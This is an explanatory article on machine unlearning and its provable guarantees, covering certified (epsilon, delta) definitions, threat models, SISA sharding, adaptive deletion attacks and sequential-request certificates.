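# Provable guarantees for machine unlearning against adversaries

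## What would it mean to prove that a model has forgotten a record?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Erasing a record from a database does not achieve this, because a model that learned from the record keeps traces of it in its numerical parameters, and attackers can sometimes recover them. Retraining the model from scratch without the record removes these traces, but *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) estimates that retraining a modern deep-learning model can take up to several weeks and cost up to millions of dollars. Researchers therefore look for faster, cheaper methods, and some try to prove that these methods leave behind nothing, or almost nothing, that retraining would have removed.

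People want deletion for legal and technical reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets individuals demand, under certain conditions, that an organisation erase their personal data. Regulators have sometimes gone further. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) cites an order in which the US Federal Trade Commission told a company to delete both departed users' data and the models it had built from that data. Operators also want to remove records that turn out to be wrong, or that an attacker planted to corrupt the model.

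### Retraining as the standard

Let D be the training data and w the model's weights. A loss function ℓ(w, x) measures how badly a model with weights w does on record x, and a training algorithm A searches for weights that make the average loss over D small. It usually uses the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and at an exact minimum the gradient is zero. A deletion request specifies a forget set F of records to remove. The rest of D is the retain set R, and the retrained model A(R) is the output of A on R alone.

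Training typically starts from random weights and goes through the records in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares probability distributions rather than single models. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model, the data and the deletion request, and it is exact if its output has the same distribution as A(R). Retraining meets this definition trivially, so the difficulty lies in meeting it with less computation.

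This standard is weaker than the word "forget" suggests. A retrained model may still classify a forgotten photograph correctly, because it generalises from similar photographs that stayed. Exact unlearning removes only the extra knowledge gained from training on F, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues. If one sister withdraws from a genetic study and the other stays, the retrained model may still reveal a good deal about the one who left. Retraining protects people only to the extent that R carries little information about F, an assumption that Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, find implicit in the usual definitions. Ginart and colleagues give the extreme case of an operation that outputs its entire dataset. It supports exact deletion, because it can output the dataset again without the record, but it gives no privacy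 to anyone who stays.

### From equal to nearly equal

Many practical methods cannot match retraining exactly, so they aim for an output that is nearly the same. A small distance between the unlearned and retrained weights is not enough to show that a record has been forgotten. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample. A linear model has d weights and d training examples, and the i-th example involves only the i-th weight. Training starts from zero, so weight i ends up nonzero only if example i was in the data. If an unlearning algorithm shrinks weight i to 0.001, the result is very close to the retrained model, whose weight i is exactly zero, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that example i was in the original data.

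What has to be close is the probability of every outcome. U gives (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

ε limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed that limit. Exact unlearning is the case ε = δ = 0. In the counterexample, let S be the set of models whose weight i is not zero. S has probability 1 after unlearning and 0 after retraining, so no ε is large enough unless δ = 1. Approximate methods usually deal with this by adding enough random noise to hide any remaining difference between their model and the retrained one.

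Guo and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every dataset and every record, so a provider can rely on the certificate before knowing who will ask for deletion. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on the first unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses a narrower version for one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set. That version is easier to test, but passing it does not establish that a method will work for the next deletion request.

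### What ε means for a guesser

The two inequalities translate into a limit on guessing. A provider tosses a fair coin and publishes the unlearned model on heads, the retrained model on tails. An adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows D, F and both algorithms but not their random draws, has to say which it was. Write p for the chance that she calls a retrained model unlearned, and q for the chance that she calls an unlearned model retrained. Let S be the set of models she calls unlearned. With this S, the first inequality becomes 1 − q ≤ e^ε·p + δ. With all the other models in place of S, the second becomes 1 − p ≤ e^ε·q + δ. Adding the two and rearranging gives

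(p + q)/2 ≥ (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)

The left side is her error rate at even odds, so with δ = 0 her accuracy is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Wasserman and Zhou found the error inequalities behind this bound for differential privacy, the older theory on which certified unlearning is modelled, and *The Symmetric alpha-Stable Privacy Mechanism* (2023) restates them. Randomised response, which reports a secret bit truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise flips it, reaches the bound exactly, so the bound cannot be tightened in general. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) treats randomised response as the worst case.

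| ε | Factor e^ε | Best accuracy: unlearned or retrained? | Unlearned models caught at 5% false alarms | Best accuracy: which of two forget sets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | at most 5.5% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | at most 13.6% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | at most 99.4% | 99.7% |

These figures assume δ = 0 and are upper bounds on how well any adversary could do. A real attack may be much less successful. Still, a certificate with ε = 5 rules out very little.

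The false-alarm column matters when an adversary must avoid wrong accusations. At ε = 1, someone who wrongly accuses only one retrained model in twenty will catch fewer than one unlearned model in seven. The last column covers whether the adversary can tell that a person's record was there and not somebody else's, which is closer to what someone who deletes data cares about. Suppose two datasets share the retain set R, and one also contained F₁, the other F₂. Whichever rule the adversary uses, a wrong guess is at least e^(−ε) times as likely as it would be if both models came from A(R), where she would be right half the time. Her accuracy is therefore at most 1 − e^(−ε)/2. Each unlearned model is within ε of A(R), so the two are within 2ε of each other. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use this last step in a proof for audits that estimate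 ε from outside. They warn that unless δ = 0, the step increases δ to (1 + e^ε)δ, which can be too large for their audit.

Not all papers define ε the same way. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy et al., 2026) replaces the two inequalities with a requirement that distinguishing between the unlearned model and its reference be at least as hard as distinguishing between a draw from a standard bell curve and a draw from the same curve shifted by ε. This definition is a tighter fit for methods that add Gaussian noise. At ε = 1, it caps the accuracy of telling the two models apart at 69.1%, compared with 73.1% under the two inequalities, so ε values from the two definitions aren't directly comparable. The paper also allows the condition to fail for a small fraction of datasets.

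The adversary can also guess about records instead of models. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) defines a game in which the adversary receives an unlearned model and some records, and has to say whether the records come from the forget set or from a test set not used in training. On any single split of the data, an attack can beat chance even against a retrained model, because some records happen to look like training data. Tu and colleagues cancel this bias by averaging over all possible splits, and prove that every adversary's advantage against retraining is then exactly zero.

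### What should the unlearned model resemble?

The inequalities above compare the unlearned model with A(R), the original training algorithm run on the retain set. Guo and colleagues chose this reference, which has the benefit that any property of the retrained model, including accuracy, carries over to the unlearned one. If retraining gives a bad model 1% of the time, a certificate with ε = 1 lets unlearning give one at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ. The drawback is that training has to be random. If A always returned the same model from the same data, an unlearning algorithm that adds noise would almost never produce that exact model, and the certificate would fail. So the provider must add noise to training, which lowers accuracy for every user even if no deletion request ever comes. Sekhari and colleagues object to the definition for this reason.

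A looser reference is any algorithm that receives only R. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, require only that such a "certifying algorithm" exist; nobody has to run it. The same certifying algorithm must work for every dataset and every forget set. If a prover could pick a new one for each case, she could write F into its code, and the condition would guarantee nothing. With a single algorithm, the protection for F is as strong as before, because the output is close to something that a program could have computed without F. However, being close to the reference no longer implies that the model is any good. An unlearning algorithm that throws the model away and returns random numbers satisfies this definition with ε = δ = 0, so accuracy needs its own proof or test.

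Sekhari and colleagues use a third reference, the output of the unlearning algorithm when it is run on the model A(R) with an empty request. Training can then be free of noise, because the unlearning algorithm adds noise both at deletion time and in the reference case. The random-number algorithm passes this test as well. The certificate still hides which records were deleted, but it no longer hides that the unlearning algorithm ran, since a model straight from noiseless training may look different from one that has been through the procedure. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, call an unlearning algorithm "lazy" if it leaves the model unchanged on an empty request. For a lazy algorithm, this third reference is A(R) again. Koloskova and colleagues' definition covers both of the other references as special cases, and their proofs mostly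 use the empty request.

Some definitions keep only one of the two inequalities. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) require that no outcome be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining, but do not require the reverse. They argue that an observer should never get strong evidence that the provider skipped retraining, but that strong evidence of retraining harms no one.

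Suppose retraining gives model X or model Y with equal chance, and the unlearning algorithm always gives X. Then X is twice as likely as under retraining, so the one-sided condition holds with ε = ln 2, about 0.69, and δ = 0. The two-sided condition fails for every ε, because Y never appears after unlearning and anyone who sees Y knows that the provider retrained. As Gupta and colleagues say, that is harmless in itself. But suppose the unlearning algorithm gives X whenever Alice's record was in the forget set and Y whenever Bob's was. The one-sided condition still holds in each case, yet an observer who knows that the provider uses this algorithm can tell Alice from Bob every time. Under a two-sided certificate with the same ε, the observer would guess correctly at most 75% of the time. The gap narrows as ε shrinks, and at ε = 0.1 the caps are 55.3% for the one-sided certificate and 54.8%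 for the two-sided one. A one-sided certificate with a moderate ε is therefore weaker than its ε suggests, at least for someone who worries about which record was deleted rather than whether the provider deleted it properly.

### Differential privacy, and why large forget sets are harder

A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any set of models by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. If someone asks to delete one record from the dataset D, leaving R, the existing model A(D) and the retrained model A(R) already satisfy this bound in both directions, so the unlearning algorithm can leave the model unchanged. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) states this as a proposition, which needs no assumption about the shape of the loss.

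Certified removal does not require differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and labels a new input by the closest one, so a provider can remove an example exactly by deleting it from the store, even though the classifier is not differentially private. Guo and colleagues see certified removal as the middle ground between retraining, which requires more computation, and differential privacy, which reduces accuracy because the noise has to hide every record, including those nobody will ever ask to delete.

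Doing nothing also works less well as the forget set grows. Removing two records takes two steps, and the limits compound:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

If the limits for one record are ε and δ, then by a property called group privacy, the limits for m records are mε and δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For example, if ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 for one record, the limits are ε = 1 and δ = 0.00016 for ten records, and ε = 5 and δ = 0.014 for fifty. In the guessing game with δ = 0, the adversary's best accuracy rises from 52.5% for one record to 73.1% for ten and 99.3% for fifty. Huang and Canonne prove the same growth for lazy unlearning algorithms that handle m requests one after another and keep no information besides the model.

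Other ways of accounting for privacy show much the same trend. Under zero-concentrated differential privacy, which measures the gap between distributions with a single number ρ, the value of ρ for a group of m records is m² times the value for one record. Since ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ, it again grows about in proportion to m, although δ no longer has to grow sharply.

An unlearning algorithm that uses F to correct the model can often do better than this. Even so, an ε is hard to interpret without the size of the forget set it covers. Guo and colleagues state their definition for one record, while Sekhari and colleagues state theirs for any set of up to m records. If m is large, an ε of 1 is a much stronger result under the second definition.

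### Against whom?

A certificate can support two claims, completeness and robustness. Completeness means that no influence of F remains beyond ε and δ. Robustness means that this holds against every adversary allowed by a stated threat model, which lists what the adversary sees, what she controls and whom she can corrupt. A proof of the two inequalities for a single request fixed in advance establishes completeness for that request, but it establishes robustness only against adversaries limited to such a request.

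A certificate for the weights also covers predictions, because inequalities that hold for the weights hold for anything computed from them without going back to F. Some methods, however, work only if the guarantee excludes the internal state that the provider saves for the next deletion. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) separates this state from the published model, and some of its algorithms publish a noisy model while keeping the noiseless one secret. The paper calls unlearning "perfect" when the saved state also meets the inequalities. Its secret-state methods are more efficient, but users have to trust the provider's security, because the guarantee doesn't protect against someone who steals the state.

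Lu and colleagues instead weaken the adversary. Suppose a provider draws a random subset C of the data, trains on C and discards everything else. To delete F, the provider retrains on what is left of C. This method fails the usual definition because real retraining would draw a fresh subset of full size from R, so the two models would differ statistically. Yet an adversary who sees the model and everything still in storage learns nothing about F. Such methods satisfy Lu and colleagues' "system-aware" definition, which compares the result with training on a representative subset, minus F. The subset may depend on the data but not on the deletion request. Weakening the adversary this way is reasonable if the discarded records are really gone, but not if copies survive in a backup.

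Every certificate that uses noise also depends on the adversary not knowing that noise. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the starting weights and the shuffled order of the training records. Noise that the algorithm draws during deletion still protects F against this adversary.

| Threat model | What the adversary sees | What she controls | Provider trusted? | Do the two inequalities suffice? |
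|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard certificate | Unlearned weights and all outputs; possibly R and the algorithms | At most a request fixed in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Secret state | Published models only | Additions and deletions fixed in advance | Yes, including its security | Yes, for the published model |
| "Perfect" unlearning | The model saved for the next deletion | Additions and deletions fixed in advance | Yes | Yes, if they hold for the saved model |
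| System-aware | Everything still in storage | Requests that ignore the random draws | Yes, to discard unused data | In a modified form |
| Known seeds | Unlearned model, starting weights, shuffle order | The choice of forget set | Yes | Only if they hold with those seeds known |
| Adaptive requests | Every model or output published so far | Each request, after seeing them | Yes | Not automatically |
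| Version comparison | The model before and after deletion | Possibly the request | Yes | No |
| Poisoning | Outputs or weights | Training records, sometimes requests | Yes | For removal, not for accuracy |
| Dishonest provider | Everything | Training, deletion and the evidence | No | No |

Adaptive requests can also arise in practice. Gupta and colleagues give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that exposes certain people in the training data, and those people then ask for deletion. Their requests depend on the random draws made in training, which violates an assumption of many proofs.

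Comparing the model before and after deletion defeats the standard certificate because both inequalities concern only the model after deletion. Someone who kept a copy of the old model has extra information that neither inequality accounts for. Neel and colleagues state this limitation explicitly, and definitions meant to protect people against such observers have to include the earlier model.

A proof that holds for every dataset also holds for one that an attacker has poisoned, so the provider can remove the attacker's records once it has found them. The proof does not help the provider find those records, and it does not guarantee that the model stays accurate if the attacker chooses which good records to delete.

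No choice of ε protects against a dishonest provider, because the certificate is a theorem about an algorithm, and a provider can publish it without ever running the algorithm.

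## Can a record be removed exactly, even when people choose deletions after seeing the model?

Exact unlearning can avoid full retraining if the provider builds the model so that each record affects only a small, known part of it. The simplest case is a model computed from sums. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number y from a list of inputs x, has the weights

w = (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ · Σ x y

Both sums run over the training records. To remove a record, the provider subtracts its term from each sum and solves for w again. This gives the same w as retraining without the record, and the amount of work doesn't depend on how many records remain.

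Cao and Yang (2015), who introduced machine unlearning, turned this into a general method. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), they put a layer with a small number of summations between the training data and the learning algorithm, so a deletion only has to update the sums. This works if the algorithm chooses all its sums before it starts. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, doesn't do this, because each step sums the records' gradients at weights that depend on all the earlier steps. Removing a record changes the first step, so every later sum was computed at the wrong weights, and subtracting the record's terms no longer corrects it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that the resulting error is unbounded unless training takes only a few steps.

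The clustering method k-means has the same problem. It repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. Ginart and colleagues adapted it for deletion by rounding the centres to a coarse grid in every iteration. Removing one point among thousands rarely shifts a mean enough to change the rounded centre. When someone asks for deletion, the provider checks whether any rounded centre would have been different without that person's point, and reruns the clustering only if one would. The rounding is specific to k-means, though, and Bourtoule and colleagues doubt that it would work for other kinds of model.

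### Training on shards

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works with any learning algorithm. The provider splits the N training records at random into S shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing gradients or weights between models. The S models vote on each prediction. To delete a record, the provider retrains only the model for that record's shard, on about N/S records. The other models never had access to the record, so they don't need to change. The proof assumes nothing about the loss function, so SISA covers neural networks, but it does require that the voting rule not be learned from the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues tried a controller that learned which models to rely on, but it would have needed unlearning too, and it improved accuracy only modestly.

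Slicing saves some more time. The provider divides each shard into R slices, trains on the first slice, saves a checkpoint, continues on the first two slices, saves again, and so on. If the deleted record was in slice 4, retraining starts from the checkpoint saved after slice 3. The later stages involve the most data and nearly always need repeating, so the expected retraining time falls only to 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the time without slices. Slicing therefore speeds up retraining by at most 1.5 times, and it requires storing R checkpoints per shard.

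A provider that collects K requests and handles them together must retrain every shard they touch. The expected number of records to retrain on is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

With 20 shards, one request requires retraining on 5% of the data, 20 requests on about 64%, and 60 requests on about 95%. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding over a single full retraining disappears once a batch has more than about three times as many requests as shards.

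In experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. By the formula, sharding alone would give speed-ups of about 3 and 1.7 times, so slicing accounts for most of the rest. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels) fell by 19.45 points. With 20 shards, each model trains on only about 64 photographs per class. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered about four points on average.

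On easy tasks, providers can use many more shards. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) tested SISA with up to 200 shards on census records (Adult), forest data (Covertype) and film reviews (SST-2).

| Shards | Accuracy: Adult | Accuracy: Covertype | Accuracy: SST-2 | Milliseconds to retrain one shard: Adult | Covertype | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 72.0% | 80.7% | 6.1 | 3,379 | 195 |
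| 50 | 83.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% | 2.2 | 160 | 105 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 70.6% | 78.6% | 1.2 | 26 | 3.5 |

On Covertype, going from 5 shards to 200 makes retraining a shard about 130 times faster and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, but the provider has to train, store and run 200 models. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes this trade-off as fundamental and as the main reason to accept approximate methods.

### Small modules and merged models

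Starting the shard models from a pretrained network avoids much of the accuracy loss. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and split only the data for a second task, CIFAR-100, into ten shards. The loss shrank to about 4 percentage points in ordinary accuracy and less than 1 point in top-5 accuracy. The guarantee then covers only CIFAR-100, so it is useful only if nobody will want to delete anything from ImageNet.

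Later methods extend this approach by training only small add-on modules. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) uses LoRA, which freezes a pre-trained network and trains small extra matrices in its layers. The paper's system, S³T, trains the matrices in the last layer on slice 1, those in the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If a deleted record is in slice 3, the provider switches off every module trained on slice 3 or later. The remaining modules never depended on that slice, so nothing needs retraining.

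A deletion in slice 1 would disable all of them, so S³T trains several copies with the slices in rotated order: 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. After a deletion in slice 1, the last copy still has three usable slices. If the next deletion is in slice 2, the provider switches to the third copy, which still has slices 3 and 4. In image-classification tests with 1,000 requests, SISA spent 2.8 times as long on deletion as S³T, and full retraining took 25 times as long. Slice-wise training lowered accuracy only slightly. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way scored 51.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

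S³T is "exact" in a looser sense than the definition. Its served model contains nothing computed from the deleted record, but it also stops using the other records in that record's slice until the next full training run. A retrained model would still use those records, so the two models do not have the same distribution. An observer who notices that a module is off also learns which slice contained the deleted record.

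In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of a pre-trained model on each user's data, then add the sum of the resulting weight changes to the original model. To delete a user, the provider subtracts that user's change. Storing every change would take too much space, so the provider keeps only the sum and recomputes the user's change by repeating the fine-tuning. The repeated run must produce the same numbers, which requires the same random seeds, deterministic GPU operations and an identical hardware and software environment. The provider must also still have the user's data.

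Adding up hundreds of users' changes hurts accuracy. Earlier merging methods fix this with a mask for each user, which selects the weights that matter for that user, but they compute the masks from the merged model, so one deletion invalidates all of them. Kuo and colleagues draw a random pattern of plus and minus signs before training and force every user's changes to follow it, so each mask depends only on that user's data and the pattern. In tests with up to 2,500 merged models, this raised accuracy by 5–80% over plain merging and used up to 250 times less compute for unlearning than other merging methods. For 500 users, the masks and the merged model take as much space as about 17 full models, compared with 500 for an ensemble with one model per user.

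A provider can also train on fewer records. Lu and colleagues give an algorithm for linear classification that selects which records to use and stores only those, but its deletion is exact only under their weaker "system-aware" definition. *IDSISA* (2026) relaxes SISA's isolation by also training the shard models on one another's outputs. A record can then influence models outside its own shard, so the provider has to retrain every model the record may have affected. The paper proves that this retraining restores exact deletion under any sequence of requests.

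"Any sequence" of deletion requests can mean any list fixed beforehand, or it can also include lists that people draw up after seeing the models. Whether SISA removes records exactly depends on which meaning is used.

### What the random split gives away

Suppose a provider has 20 records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes to shard 1 or shard 2. Ten people decide in advance to have their records deleted. SISA is exact in this case because their decisions don't depend on the coin tosses. Each of the ten remaining records is still equally likely to be in either shard, as it would be after a fresh assignment.

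Now suppose the provider publishes both models before anyone decides. Models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on, so people can work out which shard they are in, and everyone in shard 1 asks for deletion. About ten records remain, all in shard 2. SISA deletes the requested records and leaves the second model unchanged, so shard 1 is certain to be empty. Retraining with a fresh assignment of the ten remaining records would leave shard 1 empty with probability 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. With δ = 0, a certificate would therefore need e^ε ≥ 1,024, so ε would have to be at least 6.9. With 200 records, about 100 would remain and ε would have to be at least 69.

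No model still contains a deleted record, but the provider reuses the original random split of the data, and the split of the remaining records is no longer random once deletion requests depend on it. Gupta and colleagues show how badly this can damage accuracy. They construct a dataset in which every record appears twice, and split it at random among three models that memorise their records. If the two copies land in different shards, two of the three models have memorised the record and win the vote. If both copies land in the same shard, the vote fails. The ensemble therefore gets about two-thirds of the records right, and a requester who sees only the published votes can delete exactly those. Every remaining pair shares a shard, so the ensemble now gets nothing right, while retraining with a new random split would bring it back to about two-thirds.

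To rule this out, Gupta and colleagues define an adaptive requester as any procedure that picks each deletion or addition after seeing everything published so far. For every dataset and every such requester, their certificate requires that in each round, with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S | requests so far] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

where R is what remains after those requests. (They write α and β for ε and δ.) The important part is the condition "requests so far", because it takes into account what the choice of requests reveals about the random draws. γ is the share of request histories for which the bound may fail. When each record's shard is drawn independently, SISA achieves ε = δ = γ = 0 against requests fixed in advance. Against adaptive requesters, the memorising example rules out every ε, however large, as long as δ and γ are below 1/4.

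Papers define "adaptive" differently. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) counts a requester as nonadaptive even if she sees the initial model, as long as she fixes her whole list of deletions before the first one is made. By that definition, the people in the 20-record example are nonadaptive, yet they still break SISA. Gupta and colleagues count a requester as adaptive if she has seen even the first model.

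### An attack on real networks

Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA with ordinary image classifiers. They trained two or six shard models, made them public, and guessed that each record belonged to the model most confident in its correct label. They then deleted every record assigned to the first half of the shards, roughly half the data, and checked whether the models in that half became less accurate than the others. After full retraining, this happens 50% of the time because the two halves are symmetric. The table shows the results of 300 trials, with test accuracies measured before any deletion.

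| Dataset | Shards | Shard guessed correctly (chance) | Targeted half less accurate (95% interval) | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with enough noise to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.5% (50%) | 94.7–98.7% | 52.1% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 30.3% (16.7%) | 89.0–95.2% | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 59.7% (50%) | 97.6–99.9% | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 24.8% (16.7%) | 81.9–89.9% | 87.4% | 82.0% |
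| MNIST | 2 | 54.0% (50%) | 92.7–97.6% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 6 | 20.1% (16.7%) | 84.9–92.2% | 97.8% | 92.3% |

The attack works even when the attacker guesses poorly. On MNIST with two shards, she guesses the right shard for only 54% of the records, but this small advantage adds up over thousands of deletions. The test refutes exactness but can't refute much more. Retraining already produces the outcome half the time, so unlearning can at most double its probability, and a provider who claimed only ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 would pass. Only the constructed example shows that the guarantee can fail completely.

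The last column shows what happens when the provider adds noise to the gradients during training. Enough noise makes the attack's success statistically indistinguishable from chance. Gupta and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for MNIST with two shards but less so for CIFAR-10, where it is about nine points. This attack's failure does not prove that the noise would stop a better one.

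### Hiding the random bits

A proof is possible if the provider limits how much its published outputs reveal about its own random draws. Gupta and colleagues do this with differential privacy. They use it to hide the random bits that determine the shards and the training runs, rather than the training records it normally hides. Changing one random draw then barely changes the probability of any published output.

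The proof relies on a quantity called max-information, which compares the requests paired with the random bits actually used to the same requests paired with fresh bits. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any combination of bits and requests is more likely in the first case, apart from a small probability of failure. In the 20-record example, the requests reveal every coin. A particular set of coins and its matching list of requests occur together with probability 2⁻²⁰, but with fresh coins the same pair would occur with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The factor is 2²⁰, so the max-information is 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9. If the requests revealed nothing, it would be zero.

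In the proof, the requester computes her requests from the published outputs, so the requests are as private with respect to the random bits as the outputs are. A known theorem uses this privacy to bound the max-information between the bits and the requests. The distribution of the bits given the requests is therefore close to the distribution of fresh bits. With fresh bits, the requests can be treated as fixed in advance, so the earlier guarantee for fixed requests applies.

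Write ε_p and δ_p for the privacy limits on everything published and m for the number of independent random draws. A certificate (ε, δ, γ) against fixed requests becomes, against adaptive ones,

(ε + ε′, δ·e^(ε′) + √δ′, γ + √δ′)

with ε′ = O(ε_p²·m + m·√(δ_p/ε_p)) and δ′ = e^(−ε_p²·m) + O(m·√(δ_p/ε_p))

The O hides constant factors. Even if δ_p is negligible, lowering √δ′ raises ε′. To get √δ′ down to 0.01, ε_p²·m has to be about 9.2, and ε′ is a constant times the same number. If that constant were 1, the certificate would allow some outcomes to become about 10,000 times more likely. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings.

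For SISA, m is the number of shards, but only if the provider draws the shards independently. In ordinary SISA, a record in shard 1 cannot be in shard 2, so the draws are not independent. Gupta and colleagues instead let each record join each of k shards with probability 1/k. With 20 shards, about 36% of the records are in no shard, and about 26% are in more than one.

The provider also has to keep the models secret and add noise to the votes, and every answer uses up some of the privacy budget. If the budget is ε_p = 0.5 and δ_p = 0.000001, and each answer uses 0.01, the paper's formula allows 22 answers before the provider has to retrain everything. With 20 shards, those answers would also be nearly useless. Under the exponential mechanism, a standard way to pick a noisy winner, even a unanimous vote between two labels would produce the winning label only 52.5% of the time. The theorem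 shows that adaptive requests can be handled in principle for any kind of model, but the answers would be too few and too noisy to run a service.

### Methods that are already immune

The attack works because the provider reuses old random draws, so a method that doesn't reuse them is safe. Deterministic methods are the clearest case, as Gupta and colleagues note. If training has no randomness, as in least-squares regression, an exact update gives the same model as retraining for every possible list of requests, no matter how people chose them.

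The provider could also make SISA deterministic by assigning each record to a shard with a fixed public rule applied to its identifier, and by fixing all the training seeds. Retraining would then reproduce the same split. This would need the strict reproducibility that Kuo and colleagues require for merged models. It would also satisfy the definition without fixing the damage, since requesters could still empty a shard and retraining under the same rule would leave it just as empty.

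Methods that draw fresh noise after the request are immune to adaptive requests for a different reason. They typically need a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and curvature of at least some positive constant μ everywhere. Given any retain set, the algorithm computes weights within a known distance of the minimum, then adds enough noise to hide that distance. The bound on the distance holds for every dataset and every forget set, including whichever set an adaptive requester picks. Because the noise is drawn after she picks the set, it can't be correlated with anything she has seen. Given the whole history, the output has the same distribution as if the request had been fixed from the start.

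Gupta and colleagues place the methods of Guo, Neel and Sekhari and their colleagues in this group. They also include networks whose early layers are trained on data nobody will delete, and which learn from user data only in a convex final stage. Other methods in Neel and colleagues' paper depend on random draws made in training and are vulnerable, as is Ginart and colleagues' clustering method. Guo and colleagues' method fits the group less obviously, because it draws its noise when training starts and builds it into the loss function, so the argument about fresh noise does not cover it directly.

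Even when a method is immune to adaptive choice, some forget sets can be harder to remove than others. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026) show that some of these methods need far more noise when requests come mostly from one kind of user, whether or not anyone looked at the model first.

### Long sequences of requests

Some later definitions treat adaptive requests more directly. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes one where a requester makes any number of adaptive requests and then asks to delete a record y. The definition requires a simulator that never receives y but still produces nearly the same distribution of outputs. The simulator may depend on the requester's strategy, so the definition no longer compares unlearning with plain retraining. But Cianfarani and Cohen observe that non-adaptive definitions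 remain popular.

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) compares the current model with a counterfactual run in which only the latest group to leave was never in the data, while all earlier deletions took place just as they did. The usual certificate compares the current model with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far. After 100 users with 50 records each have left, that means retraining without any of their 5,000 records, even if the latest request concerns only 50. The noise or computation then has to grow with every request, so early leavers are easier to protect than late ones.

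For a μ-strongly convex loss, Benarroch and colleagues prove that this keeps the noise needed per request bounded and that the loss of accuracy levels off. Let g be the size of the group, M a bound on the gradient of any one record's loss, and η the step size. Each gradient step multiplies the gap between the real run and the counterfactual run by c = 1 − ημ, while the g extra records add at most ηgM to it. The gap therefore never exceeds gM/μ, however many requests came before. Once the group has left, both runs take K steps on the same data, which shrinks the gap to at most c^K·gM/μ, so the noise only has to mask a gap of that size. In tests with logistic regression on handwritten characters, where each request removed all of one user's records, the method needed fewer correction steps than existing sequential methods and gave better results than differentially private training.

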